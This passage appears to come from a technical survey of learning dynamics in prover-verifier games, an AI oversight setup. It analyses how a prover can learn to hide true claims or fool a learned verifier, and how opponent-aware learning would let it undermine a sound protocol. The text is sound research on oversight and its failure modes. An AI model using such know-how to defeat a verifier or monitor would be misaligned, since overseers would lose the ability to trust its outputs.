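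Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, analysed this game under the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads through a population when it earns more than average. With two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to a perfect code. If one state is more likely, a set of starting points with positive volume leads instead to receivers who always choose the act for that state. In simulations with one state nearly certain, that set was almost as large as the set leading to a perfect code.

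A receiver who always bets on a state that occurs 90% of the time is right 90% of the time without reading anything, so even a perfect code can improve its accuracy by only ten percentage points. Likewise, a verifier loses less accuracy by ignoring the prover when most claims in the training set are true, or most are false. Anil and colleagues trained on balanced labels in both tasks, which removes this particular cause.

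With three or more states, the population can also get stuck on an imperfect code, even if all the states are equally likely. Two states can share one signal while a third has two signals to itself. The receiver then has to guess between the first two, and is right two times out of three overall. The population can stay there because no signal is left unused for a better code to take over. Pawlowitsch (2008), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, characterised all the strategies that are stable in the weak sense that a rare newcomer can do as well but not better. Some of these strategies are imperfect codes, so the replicator dynamics can fail to reach the best one.

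Huttegger pointed out that a population using one of these partly successful codes can drift among variants that earn the same payoff until it reaches one that a perfect code can displace. In *Signals*, Skyrms describes how any uniform mutation, however slight, collapses a whole line of pooling equilibria (in which the sender uses the same signal for every state) to a single point. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) reports when a population can get stuck near that point. With two unequally likely states and equal mutation rates for senders and receivers, almost every starting point leads to a perfect code. But if receivers mutate much less than senders, a population in which receivers nearly always choose the same act becomes stable. Mutation isn't the same as a learning rate, but the result suggests that a receiver that stops experimenting early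 is a greater risk than a sender that does.

Individual learners can also get stuck. In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) studied a sender who chooses a signal for each state and a receiver who chooses an act for each signal. Both choose each option with probability proportional to the rewards it has earned so far in that situation. Earlier work had shown that with two states, two signals and two acts, this always ends in a perfect code. For larger games, Hu and colleagues proved that the expected payoff rises on average and converges, but not necessarily to its maximum. Any code has a positive probability of emerging if no state with several signals shares one of them with another state.

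That allows some very poor codes. With ten states and ten signals, nine states could share one signal while the tenth used the other nine. The players would then succeed 20% of the time, against 10% for guessing and 100% for a perfect code. The theorem shows that this can happen but not how likely it is. So in these games with equally likely states, complete babbling is fragile, and the usual failure is a code that works only partly.

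### Learning when they disagree

A prover and verifier want the same outcome only when the claim is true. The Sir Philip Sidney game, a model from biology, has the same structure. Huttegger and colleagues describe it as a game between a child, who wants food whether or not it is needy, and a parent, who wants to feed the child only if it is needy. Honest signalling is possible if signalling lowers the child's payoff enough and a needy child gains more from being fed than one that isn't needy.

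Partly honest equilibria can exist when faking a signal carries a penalty too small to deter it entirely. Suppose one claim in three is true, and the verifier gets a reward for each correct decision to accept or reject. The prover gets a reward of 1 for each accepted claim. It can attach a seal to a true claim without penalty, but forging one on a false claim carries a penalty of 0.3. If the prover never forged seals, the verifier would accept every sealed claim, so the prover would gain by forging. If it always forged them, the verifier would reject every sealed claim, and forging would only bring the penalty. In equilibrium, the prover forges seals for half of the false claims, which makes half of the sealed claims true, and the verifier accepts 30% of sealed claims, so the expected reward from a forgery equals its penalty. The seal is informative because it raises the probability that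 a claim is true from one in three to one in two, but it does not prove the claim.

Ordinary training may not find such an equilibrium. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) tested four learning methods, including projected gradient ascent and PPO (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), on small signalling games. In games whose only equilibrium was partly revealing, three of the methods failed to converge, and the fourth, an optimistic form of mirror ascent, converged only some of the time.

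The methods did much better with strict equilibria, in which every alternative choice leaves a player worse off. Sahitaj and colleagues proved that, if every signal is in use, an equilibrium has a local stability property exactly when it is strict. This property guarantees that two families of learning methods converge to the equilibrium if they start close enough. The region from which convergence is guaranteed is larger when the players lose more by deviating, and smaller when the gains from deviating change quickly as strategies shift. In their experiments, all four methods also converged reliably in games with a single strict pooling equilibrium. So learning can converge reliably to an equilibrium in which the signal reveals nothing, if the sender strictly prefers that signal.

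An equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates from it does worse. The babbling equilibrium of a prover-verifier game, in which the verifier ignores the prover's messages, isn't strict because every message earns the prover the same payoff. A complete and sound protocol isn't strict either, because no message can convince the verifier of a false claim, so the prover's payoff is the same whichever one it sends. The convergence theorem for strict equilibria therefore gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

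### When committing first adds nothing

If the verifier has a perfect rule, making it commit to a strategy before the prover moves rules out babbling, the equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover. Hart and colleagues identified a class of games with hard evidence in which the listener, who plays the verifier's role, does just as well without committing.

In one of their examples a dean sets a professor's salary and wants it to match the professor's value. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value, which averages 60. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Professors can hide evidence but can't invent it. In equilibrium those with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence hide it, so the dean pays anyone who shows nothing the average value of that group:

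$$\frac{0.5\times 60+0.25\times 30}{0.75}=50.$$

Announcing a salary policy in advance would not help the dean, because the best policy is the one the dean would follow anyway. To make professors reveal bad evidence, the policy would have to pay them more for showing it than for showing nothing. But professors with bad evidence are worth less than those with nothing to show, so paying them more would move salaries away from what professors are worth.

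Hart and colleagues proved that this holds for every game of this type in which every sender wants the highest possible reward and the listener has a single best reward for any belief about who is sending the message. The result also needs a refinement they call truth-leaning, under which a sender who gains nothing by hiding evidence reveals it, and there is a tiny chance that a sender reveals everything regardless.

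Commitment becomes useful again if senders want different things. In an example from Hart and colleagues, half the professors are worth 60 and have no evidence, while the other half are worth 30 and have bad evidence. Those with bad evidence want a salary as close as possible to 50. Without commitment, nobody shows evidence and the dean pays everyone 45, which is 15 away from each professor's value. If the dean commits to paying 30 for bad evidence and 75 for none, professors with bad evidence prefer to show it, and only the others get the wrong salary. The dean has to commit because, once the professors with bad evidence have shown it, the dean would do better by paying the others 60 instead of 75.

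A prover looks more like the professors in the first example, since it always wants acceptance. In papers from 2004 and 2006 that Hart and colleagues discuss, Glazer and Rubinstein studied listeners who can only accept or reject. They showed that the best policy such a listener could commit to is also an equilibrium outcome without commitment. This result doesn't rule out worse equilibria, such as babbling in the prover-verifier game.

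Babbling can still be a Nash equilibrium when professors have hard evidence to show. If no professor ever shows it, Nash equilibrium doesn't restrict how the dean would react to it, and if the dean would ignore it, professors have no reason to show it. Sequential equilibrium is a stricter test that requires the dean to react sensibly even to messages that nobody sends, and this eliminates babbling in the salary example.

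In a slightly richer version, 20% of professors have only good evidence and are worth 102, while 5% have both good and bad evidence and are worth 42. Babbling survives if the dean suspects that anyone showing good evidence is probably hiding bad evidence. The dean must put that probability at 70% or more to keep the offer at or below the babbling salary of 60, even though only 20% of professors with good evidence also have bad evidence. Truth-leaning excludes this outcome because the rare professor who reveals everything shows the dean what good evidence by itself is worth.

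### What a learned verifier lacks

These results assume a receiver that reacts correctly to messages that nobody sends, but a neural network learns its reactions from the messages it receives. In the games that Sahitaj and colleagues analysed, the gradient for the receiver's response to a signal is proportional to how often that signal arrives. A signal that arrives once in ten thousand rounds affects training very little, and an unused one has no effect. The verifier's reaction when it first sees a proof therefore depends on how its weights happen to generalise.

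In *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, Fudenberg and He (2017) explain how people could learn sensible reactions to unusual signals. New senders don't know how receivers will respond, so they experiment, and senders with more to gain from a signal try it more often. Receivers can then learn who tends to send it. This depends on different kinds of senders having different payoffs. The prover gets the same payoff from acceptance whether the claim is true or false, so it has no comparable reason to try a proof more often when the claim is true.

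The evidence also may not be hard. In the salary example, nobody can forge an acceptance letter, but a learned verifier can accept messages that prove nothing. Once the prover finds such a message, it can send it with false claims too, and the game becomes cheap talk again.

Unravelling also requires the listener to know that the sender has the evidence. Suppose half of all claims are true and the prover finds a proof for only 80% of the true ones. Unproved true claims make up 10% of the total and false claims 50%, so one unproved claim in six is true. The verifier therefore accepts unproved claims, including false ones, with probability one sixth. A better prover or a task with easier proofs to find would lower that probability.

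Nor does gradient training supply truth-leaning. When two messages earn the prover the same loss, nothing in the loss favours the more revealing one.

### Pretraining the prover and speeding up the verifier

Anil and colleagues used two methods to keep the verifier from ignoring messages early in training. They describe both as ways to make learning faster and more consistent, not as essential. Because they report the best of four runs on the image task, their results don't show how often babbling would have occurred without these methods.

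One remedy is to update the verifier several times for each update of the prover. If early messages happen to carry a little information, a verifier that learns quickly can start accepting some messages more often than others before the prover changes them, which gives the prover a gradient to follow. The extra updates don't help if the verifier has nothing to check. In the example with messages A and B, a faster verifier would only track the code more closely as it disappeared. The small task on which Anil and colleagues gave the verifier extra updates does have hard evidence, because the prover can't send the message "1" when the input is 0.

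The other method is to pretrain the prover on the task itself. Before the game began, Anil and colleagues trained the prover with two extra outputs, one that classified the image and one that reconstructed it. The prover's first messages were then likely to contain features that correlated with the right answer, so the verifier could lower its loss by reading them. This has some of the effect of truth-leaning, because the prover sends informative messages before it has any incentive to. It can't guarantee that the verifier will go on to check anything, because a verifier can also lower its loss by copying the answer from the message.

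Pretraining made no difference on the small task, probably because the task was so simple. On the image task, 100 steps of pretraining brought the prover to about 80% accuracy at classifying images and made later training considerably faster. Almost all the benefit came from classification, and reconstruction had no significant effect.

Pretraining the prover until it stopped improving made the results worse. Anil and colleagues connect this with neural collapse, a late stage of training in which a classifier's internal representations of examples in the same class become nearly identical. They didn't investigate further, but the explanation would fit the task, because a network that only has to name the colour of the plus can discard its position, which the verifier needs.

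## What each player's gradient leaves out

In gradient play, each network's gradient treats the other network as fixed. A Stackelberg leader's gradient has an extra term for how the other network will react to the update. Whether omitting this term does harm depends on which network's gradient omits it. In the simplest task that Anil and colleagues analysed, a prover trained without the term learns to prove its true claims, while a prover trained with it learns to hide everything.

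### The leader's full gradient

Suppose the verifier leads, and write $r(w_v)$ for the prover's best response to the verifier's weights $w_v$. The verifier's loss then depends only on its own weights, but in two ways: directly, and through what the prover does in response. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_v}{dw_v}=\nabla_v\mathcal{L}_v+\left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial w_v}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_p\mathcal{L}_v .$$

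The unknown part is $\partial r/\partial w_v$, the rate at which the prover's best response shifts. The implicit function theorem supplies it. At a best response the prover's own gradient, $\nabla_p\mathcal{L}_p$, is zero, and it has to stay zero as the verifier changes and the prover keeps up. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\nabla^2_{pp}\mathcal{L}_p\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial w_v}+\nabla^2_{pv}\mathcal{L}_p=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial w_v}=-\left(\nabla^2_{pp}\mathcal{L}_p\right)^{-1}\nabla^2_{pv}\mathcal{L}_p .$$

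The matrix $\nabla^2_{pp}\mathcal{L}_p$, called the Hessian, describes how the prover's loss curves in its own weights. The matrix $\nabla^2_{pv}\mathcal{L}_p$ describes how the prover's gradient changes when the verifier moves. The prover therefore shifts furthest when the verifier disturbs its gradient a lot and its loss is nearly flat. Putting this into the chain rule gives the full gradient:

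$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_v}{dw_v}=\underbrace{\nabla_v\mathcal{L}_v}_{\text{own gradient}}\;\underbrace{-\left(\nabla^2_{pv}\mathcal{L}_p\right)^{\!\top}\left(\nabla^2_{pp}\mathcal{L}_p\right)^{-1}\nabla_p\mathcal{L}_v}_{\text{response term}} .$$

Fiez and colleagues derived this formula for a general leader and follower. It requires an invertible Hessian. It is also local, so it accounts for small changes in the follower's current best response but not for a jump to a completely different one. Swapping the subscripts gives the full gradient for a prover that leads.

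Hammond and Adam-Day use the same formula for their verifier-leading update, but the printed version is missing a bracket after the step size $\alpha^v$. It subtracts $\alpha^v$ times the verifier's own gradient, then subtracts the product of the three derivatives. The product should be inside the bracket with a minus sign, so the printed term has the wrong sign and isn't multiplied by the step size. If the own gradient is 0.4, the product is 0.7 and the step size is 0.01, the correct update raises the weight by 0.003, but the printed one lowers it by 0.704. The error doesn't affect their experiments, which used other training methods, but anyone who codes the formula as printed will get the wrong update.

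### The binary erasure channel

Anil and colleagues worked out both kinds of prover gradient for a task they call the binary erasure channel, after a standard model of a communication line that can lose a symbol but never corrupt it. The task extends the one-bit game in which the prover either sent the input or hid it behind message 2. Now, for each input separately, the prover can send either the input itself or message 2, the "erasure", with any probability. It can't send "1" when the input is 0, or "0" when the input is 1. There can be many erasure messages, but Anil and colleagues merge them into one in the proof.

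Let $a$ be the probability that the prover reveals a true claim by sending "1", and $b$ the probability that it reveals a false one by sending "0". The verifier accepts with probability $q_0$, $q_1$ or $q_2$ after each message. If a share $s$ of the claims behind a message are true, and the verifier's labels are smoothed with strength $\lambda$, its best response is to accept that message with probability

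$$q=\frac{s+\lambda}{1+2\lambda} .$$

The share $s$ is 1 for "1", 0 for "0" and $(1-a)/(2-a-b)$ for an erasure, so only $q_2$ depends on what the prover does. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $a=b=0.5$, the verifier accepts "1" with probability 0.917, "0" with probability 0.083 and an erasure with probability 0.5. The prover's loss, added up over the two inputs, is

$$\mathcal{L}_p=-a\log q_1-b\log q_0-(2-a-b)\log q_2 .$$

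A prover in gradient play treats the three acceptance probabilities as fixed, so its gradient in $a$ is $\log q_2-\log q_1$, which is −0.606 here. Training moves against the gradient, so $a$ rises. The prover uses "1" more often for true claims because "1" is more convincing than an erasure. The gradient in $b$ is $\log q_2-\log q_0=1.792$, so $b$ falls and the prover reveals fewer of its false claims.

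Both changes raise the share of erasures that come from false claims, so the verifier lowers $q_2$, which gives the prover an even stronger reason to send "1" when it can. Gradient descent thus reproduces the unravelling in the salesperson example. The process stops at $a=1$, where only false claims produce erasures and the verifier treats an erasure exactly like a "0". Anil and colleagues proved that gradient play ends there from any start in which the prover sends every message available to it with positive probability. That condition rules out starting from complete silence, where the verifier would never see a "1" and couldn't learn what it means.

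A prover that leads also counts the effect of its choices on $q_2$. For $a$, the response term is

$$\frac{1-b}{1-a+\lambda(2-a-b)},$$

which is +0.833 at $a=b=0.5$. Adding it to −0.606 gives +0.227, so $a$ now falls. For $b$ the response term is −0.833, which reduces the gradient from 1.792 to 0.958 without changing its sign. Both probabilities fall, and Anil and colleagues proved that they go on falling until the prover sends nothing but erasures. This is the flood-the-zone outcome, reached by gradient descent.

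A single step shows how the two gradients can point in opposite directions. At $a=b=0.5$ the prover's loss is 1.979. If $a$ rises to 0.6 and the verifier stays fixed, the loss drops to 1.918. Once the verifier adjusts, the loss rises to 2.006, higher than at the start. A prover in gradient play keeps taking such steps because its gradient leaves out the verifier's adjustment. It eventually reaches the sound protocol with $b$ close to 0, which is the result the verifier needs, but its loss there is about 2.57, compared with 1.39 if it had revealed nothing.

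The temptation to hide grows as the protocol gets close to sound:

| $a$ | $b$ | Acceptance of an erasure | Own gradient in $a$ | Response term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | −0.606 | +0.833 | +0.227 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.250 | −1.299 | +2.667 | +1.367 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.125 | −1.992 | +6.333 | +4.341 |

Near the sound protocol, the verifier rejects most erasures, and the logarithm makes each rejection add heavily to the prover's loss. Mixing a few more true claims in with the erasures would then reduce that loss substantially. The sound outcome therefore depends on the prover's gradient continuing to leave out the verifier's reaction. If the gradient began to include that reaction late in training, the prover could reduce its loss by more than if the gradient had included it from the start.

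### The same task with neural networks

Anil and colleagues also trained small networks on this task, with 16 possible messages. The verifier soon learned to associate "0" with false claims, and after about 400 iterations it had learned the full protocol of accepting "1" and rejecting everything else.

They then froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover against it for 500 more steps and then by optimising the messages directly. It accepted every true claim and no false ones. A second verifier, trained with a prover that always argued for the correct answer, accepted every true claim but also every false one. (The results table labels this last score as zero precision, which is impossible for a verifier that accepts every true claim. The caption calls it specificity, the share of false claims rejected, and that fits.)

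The networks therefore reached the equilibrium that the theorem predicts for gradient play. But the perfect scores don't show how reliably networks reach it, because Anil and colleagues stopped training once the frozen verifier scored perfectly. A large batch, wider networks and the Adam optimiser were crucial, and five verifier updates per prover update, chosen from a range of 1 to 50, made training more consistent. The theorem has no such conditions because its gradient updates change the probabilities $a$ and $b$ directly rather than through a network's weights.

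### Why a slow prover doesn't become the leader

The theorem's statement requires only "reasonable learning rates", but the proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover and so is always at its best response. To reach a verifier-leading equilibrium, Hammond and Adam-Day instead recommend making the verifier learn much more slowly than the prover.

In the binary erasure channel, a fast verifier doesn't make the prover the leader. The slow prover faces a verifier that has already reacted to its last move, but the prover's gradient leaves out the verifier's reaction to its next one. A slower player leads only if its gradient includes this response term or the term is zero in that game. If being slower were enough, a fast verifier would be a serious mistake, because it would make the prover the leader.

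The term is zero in zero-sum games. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give an example in which one player chooses $x$ to make $f$ small and the other chooses $y$ to make it large:

$$f(x,y)=-x^2+5xy-y^2 .$$

The best reply to $x$ is $y=2.5x$, which gives $f=5.25x^2$, so a leader choosing $x$ to minimize $f$ does best at $x=0$. But if $y$ stayed at 0, $f$ would equal $-x^2$, and $x=0$ would be the worst choice. The point $(0,0)$ is therefore a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

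Gradient play can still find it. The leader's own gradient is $-2x+5y$. When the follower is at its best reply, $y=2.5x$, this gradient equals $10.5x$, which is the slope of $5.25x^2$. It leaves nothing out because the leader's loss is $f$, and $f$ is flat in $y$ at the follower's best reply. A small reaction by the follower therefore has no first-order effect on the leader's loss.

The follower must also learn fast enough. In this example, gradient play with very small steps settles at $(0,0)$ only if $y$ learns faster than $x$, and at equal speeds the players circle it. Jin and colleagues proved that, as the follower's speed advantage grows without limit, the stable resting points of gradient play become exactly the local Stackelberg equilibria, apart from some degenerate cases. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) showed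 that a finite advantage is enough. Each suitably regular equilibrium is stable when the ratio of the follower's learning rate to the leader's is above some threshold, and each stable resting point that isn't an equilibrium becomes unstable above its own threshold.

These thresholds depend on the point, so a safe ratio can't be known before training. *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (2022) notes that the ratio recommended by earlier theory grows with the square of the problem's condition number (a measure of how unevenly the loss curves) and becomes infinite for general games. In practice, people often use similar step sizes for both networks when training generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake data and the other tries to spot it. The guarantees also hold only if training starts near the equilibrium. Fiez (2021), in *Learning and Decision-Making in Competitive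 and Uncertain Systems*, proved convergence from any start, but only for zero-sum games in which the follower's problem is well behaved, for example because its objective is strongly concave.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) uses this property to train language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. One model, the leader, writes an answer, and a second, the follower, is given that answer and trained to write one that people would prefer. The leader is trained to increase the same objective that the follower is trained to decrease, so each can follow its own gradient at its own speed without computing a response term.

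A prover and a verifier have no such shared objective. In the binary erasure channel, a verifier at its best response gains nothing by changing $q_2$, but the prover would still benefit a great deal from a higher $q_2$. The verifier's reaction therefore has a first-order effect on the prover's loss, and that effect is the response term of +0.833.

### When the verifier can ignore the prover's reaction

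For a verifier that leads, the term can vanish even though the game isn't zero-sum. Suppose the prover can choose the best message for each input separately, and write $a(x,z)$ for the probability that the verifier accepts input $x$ with message $z$. The slopes of the two losses with respect to the message are

$$\nabla_z\mathcal{L}_p=-\frac{\nabla_z a}{a},\qquad \nabla_z\mathcal{L}_v=\begin{cases}-\nabla_z a/a & \text{if the claim is true,}\\[2pt] \ \ \nabla_z a/(1-a) & \text{if the claim is false.}\end{cases}$$

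Both losses depend on the message only through the acceptance probability. At the most convincing message, $\nabla_z a$ is zero, so the gradients of both losses with respect to the message are zero too. The response term is therefore zero, and the verifier's own gradient is its full gradient. This is an instance of Danskin's theorem, which says that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient with the maximising choice held fixed, provided that choice is unique.

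A slow verifier can also work, because when the prover has found the most convincing message for every claim, ordinary gradient descent lowers the same loss that a verifier that moves first would minimize.

However, a slow verifier is more sensitive to its starting point. Suppose the verifier in the binary erasure channel starts out accepting "0" with probability 0.2, "1" with probability 0.3 and an erasure with probability 0.6. A fast prover sends erasures for every claim. Half of the claims are true, so the verifier learns to accept erasures with probability 0.5. This is still above 0.3, so the prover never switches to "1" and the verifier never learns what "1" means. The result is babbling, even though every response term is zero and no small change would help the verifier. If the verifier had started out accepting "1" with probability 0.55, its acceptance of erasures would have fallen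 below that, the prover would have switched to "1" for true claims, and the two would have reached the sound protocol.

Anil and colleagues therefore claim only local convergence for the verifier-leading version of this task. A verifier that learns quickly avoids the trap because it learns the meaning of "1" from a few examples before the prover stops sending it.

It may therefore help to give the verifier more updates early in training and the prover more later. The extra verifier updates that Anil and colleagues used help a code form. The verifier then needs to train against the strongest attacks on that code, and giving the prover more updates at that stage helped turn a "nearly robust" protocol into a fully robust one. On the image task, though, starting with equal numbers of updates sped up convergence and did no harm, so the verifier doesn't always need more updates early on.

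### When the reaction matters again

The argument for ignoring the prover's reaction assumes that the prover optimises each message separately. But a network uses the same weights for every input, so changing its message for one claim can change its messages for others. Its training stops when the gradients from all the claims sum to zero, even if the individual gradients are not zero. The verifier's loss weighs true and false claims differently from the prover's, so it can still have a nonzero gradient with respect to the prover's weights at that point.

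In an extreme case, the prover has to send the same number $m$ with one true and one false claim. Suppose the verifier accepts the true claim with probability $e^{-(m-1)^2}$ and the false one with probability $e^{-1-(m-v)^2}$. The true claim is most convincing at $m=1$. The false one is most convincing at $m=v$, a weak spot whose position the verifier controls. The prover's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_p=(m-1)^2+1+(m-v)^2,$$

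so its best response is the halfway point, $m=(1+v)/2$.

At $v=0$ the prover sends 0.5. The verifier's own gradient in $v$ is +0.40, which pushes $v$ down and moves the weak spot away from the message. The prover then moves its message toward the weak spot and becomes less convincing on the true claim. Adding the response term of −0.70 gives a full gradient of −0.30, so the verifier should raise $v$.

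The difference builds up over training. If the verifier follows its own gradient to $v=-1$, its total loss over the two claims rises from 0.59 to 1.15, and its acceptance of the true claim falls from 78% to 37%. With further training, that acceptance rate would fall almost to zero. The full gradient leads to $v=1$, where the verifier's loss is 0.46 and it always accepts the true claim, though it also accepts the false one 37% of the time. Some error is unavoidable because no perfect rule exists in this example. If the prover could send a separate message for each claim, it would send 1 with the true claim and $v$ with the false one. The position of the weak spot would then make no difference, and both parts of the gradient would be zero.

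Real provers fall between these cases. A large network can adapt its message to each input with little interference between inputs, which makes the missing term small. A prover with limited capacity, or one that hasn't finished learning, has to compromise more. Optimising each message directly would remove the problem, but Anil and colleagues used that method to test their verifiers, not to train them.

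Ties between attacks cause a different difficulty. Suppose two messages fool the verifier equally often and the prover uses one of them. The verifier's gradient then reduces acceptance of that message, possibly by making the other one more convincing. Jin and colleagues point out that the follower's best achievable value can have a kink even when the underlying function is perfectly smooth. In one of their examples,

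$$f(x,y)=0.2xy-\cos y,$$

with $y$ limited to a bounded range, the leader's best choice is $x=0$, where $y=\pi$ and $y=-\pi$ are equally good replies. The leader's own gradient there is $0.2y$, which is +0.63 for one reply and −0.63 for the other. It is never zero, so a leader following it would step away from its best choice whichever reply it faced.

Gradient steps can still work when the loss has kinks. Jin and colleagues analysed a leader that takes gradient steps against a nearly best reply, recomputed at each step. If the steps are small enough, the leader gets close to a stationary point of its worst-case loss, up to an error proportional to how far the replies fall short of the best one. Training on false claims alone has this structure, because the verifier minimises its loss against the most convincing message. The quality of the attack used in training then limits how well the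 verifier can do.

### Putting the response term back

Computing the response term exactly involves the prover's Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a prover with a million weights. Hammond and Adam-Day describe the calculation as intractable for large provers.

The exact method is practical in small games. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) applies it to a leader that randomises over a fixed list of actions. A regularising term smooths out the kinks in the follower's response. At every step the algorithm solves the follower's problem, solves one system of linear equations to find how the response would shift if the leader's strategy changed, and updates that strategy. It repeats the search from random starting points because the gradient is still only local.

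A cheaper method looks one step ahead. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed the rule known as LOLA, in which each learner assumes that its opponent is about to take one ordinary gradient step and takes account of how its own choices will alter that step. For a verifier facing a prover with learning rate $\eta$, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_v\mathcal{L}_v-\eta\left(\nabla^2_{pv}\mathcal{L}_p\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_p\mathcal{L}_v .$$

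This is the full gradient with the inverse Hessian replaced by $\eta$. It accounts for only one step of the prover's reaction. Unrolling, a method from the training of generative adversarial networks, extends this to several steps. In the shared-message example, one prover step with a learning rate of 0.05 covers a fifth of the distance to the best response, which gives the following results.

| Prover steps the verifier anticipates | Response term | Verifier's gradient in $v$ |
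|---|---|---|
| 0 (gradient play) | 0 | +0.40 |
| 1 (LOLA) | −0.14 | +0.26 |
| 4 | −0.41 | −0.01 |
| 10 | −0.63 | −0.22 |
| Full best response | −0.70 | −0.30 |

When the verifier looks one step ahead, its gradient is smaller but still has the wrong sign. The verifier has to look at least four steps ahead for the sign to be right.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA mainly on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Ordinary gradient learners usually learned to defect, while pairs of LOLA learners learned tit-for-tat, cooperating as long as the other did. The basic rule requires second derivatives and access to the opponent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues also developed versions that estimate the derivatives from sampled play and infer the opponent's parameters from its behaviour.

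*COLA* (2022) explains that when both players use LOLA, each wrongly assumes the other is a simple gradient learner, and LOLA's extra term can push the pair away from a stable resting point. It proposes a method that makes the players' assumptions about each other consistent. *LOQA* (2024) lists other fixes, including one that blends LOLA with a more stable look-ahead rule. Hammond and Adam-Day mention the same blend as a way to get local convergence, but converging to a stable resting point doesn't make the resulting protocol sound.

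In a prover-verifier game, the effect of LOLA also depends on which player uses it. Suppose the prover in the binary erasure channel uses LOLA to account for one gradient step by the verifier on its acceptance probabilities. At $a=b=0.5$ the extra term is $+4\eta$, where $\eta$ is now the verifier's assumed learning rate. Once $\eta$ exceeds 0.15, this term outweighs the prover's own gradient of −0.606, and the prover starts to hide true claims. Opponent-aware learning made cooperation more likely in the Stag Hunt, where both players gain from cooperating, but here it would let the prover undermine the protocol.

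A player can also account for the other side's response without computing second derivatives. In the method Zrnic and colleagues used, the slower player makes a small random change to its strategy, waits for the other side to react, then measures its own loss and adjusts. The method doesn't require the other side's loss function. A prover that learned this way would measure a rise in its loss from 1.979 to 2.006 after revealing more true claims, and would reverse the change. A prover in gradient play responds to the drop to 1.918 that occurs before the verifier reacts, so it keeps revealing more.

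The method needs many trials. To train a model with a single feature, Zrnic and colleagues ran one of their simulations for 50,000 rounds, with 200 updates by the faster player in each. Their bound on the total excess loss also grows with the number of parameters, which makes the method unattractive for a neural network.

Their results also show that letting the untrusted side lead isn't always bad. In one example, people shift their features to get a higher score from a linear regression, and the model's owner wants accurate predictions. If people can shift their features by up to 2 units and the true coefficient vector has length 1, the owner's avoidable loss is 0.40 when the owner leads and 0.25 when the people lead. The people also do better by leading, with a loss of −0.5 instead of −0.4. When they lead, they shift their features by only 1 unit, because a bigger shift would make the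 model rely less on those features. A leading prover anticipates the verifier's reaction in much the same way, but under log loss its best strategy is to convey no information.

Decisions made outside the training loop can also introduce foresight. Suppose developers train several provers, let a verifier adapt to each one, and keep the prover with the lowest loss. Each prover may have followed only its own gradient, but the developers compare their losses after the verifier has reacted. In the binary erasure channel, that comparison would favour the prover that revealed the least.

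## Cycling, and resting points that are not equilibria

Two networks that each follow their own gradient can circle an equilibrium without reaching it, or come to rest at a point that isn't an equilibrium. Both happen even in games where each player chooses a single number.

### A game that runs in circles

Suppose one player chooses $x$ and wants the product $f(x,y)=xy$ to be small, while the other chooses $y$ and wants it to be large. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both players update at the same moment with step size $\eta$, then $x$ becomes $x-\eta y$ and $y$ becomes $y+\eta x$, and the squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

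$$(x-\eta y)^2+(y+\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Every step therefore multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance grows by only 0.5% per step, but about 145-fold over 1,000 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral without reversing it. With $\eta=0.01$, the distance still grows by 65% over 10,000 steps.

If the players take turns, so that $y$ responds to the new $x$, the quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ stays constant. The players go round a nearly circular ellipse, taking about 63 steps per lap at $\eta=0.1$. Timescale separation, where one player learns faster, only stretches the ellipse, because neither player's loss has any curvature in its own variable.

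Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same motion in a very simple generative adversarial network (GAN), the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at 0, the generator puts all its output at one point, and the discriminator scores points with a straight line whose slope it can change. The slope pushes the generator towards the real data, but it is steepest when the generator reaches them, so the generator overshoots. Mescheder and colleagues proved that simultaneous updates always move away from the equilibrium. For alternating updates they ruled out only fast convergence, but in their experiments training settled into stable cycles. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) shows that a newer GAN loss has the same gradients in this example, so training still cycles without regularisation.

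### Rotation in larger games

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that circling is normal in a large class of zero-sum games. In these games, each player has a finite list of actions and adds up what every action would have earned so far. The player favours the actions with the highest totals, while a penalty called a regulariser stops it from jumping straight to the best one. If the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, almost every learning path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called recurrence. If no such equilibrium exists, the players abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and keep moving among the rest. Learning can settle down only when the game has a single equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

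These results are for continuous time, in effect infinitely small steps. The players' strategies don't converge to equilibrium, but their averages over time do.

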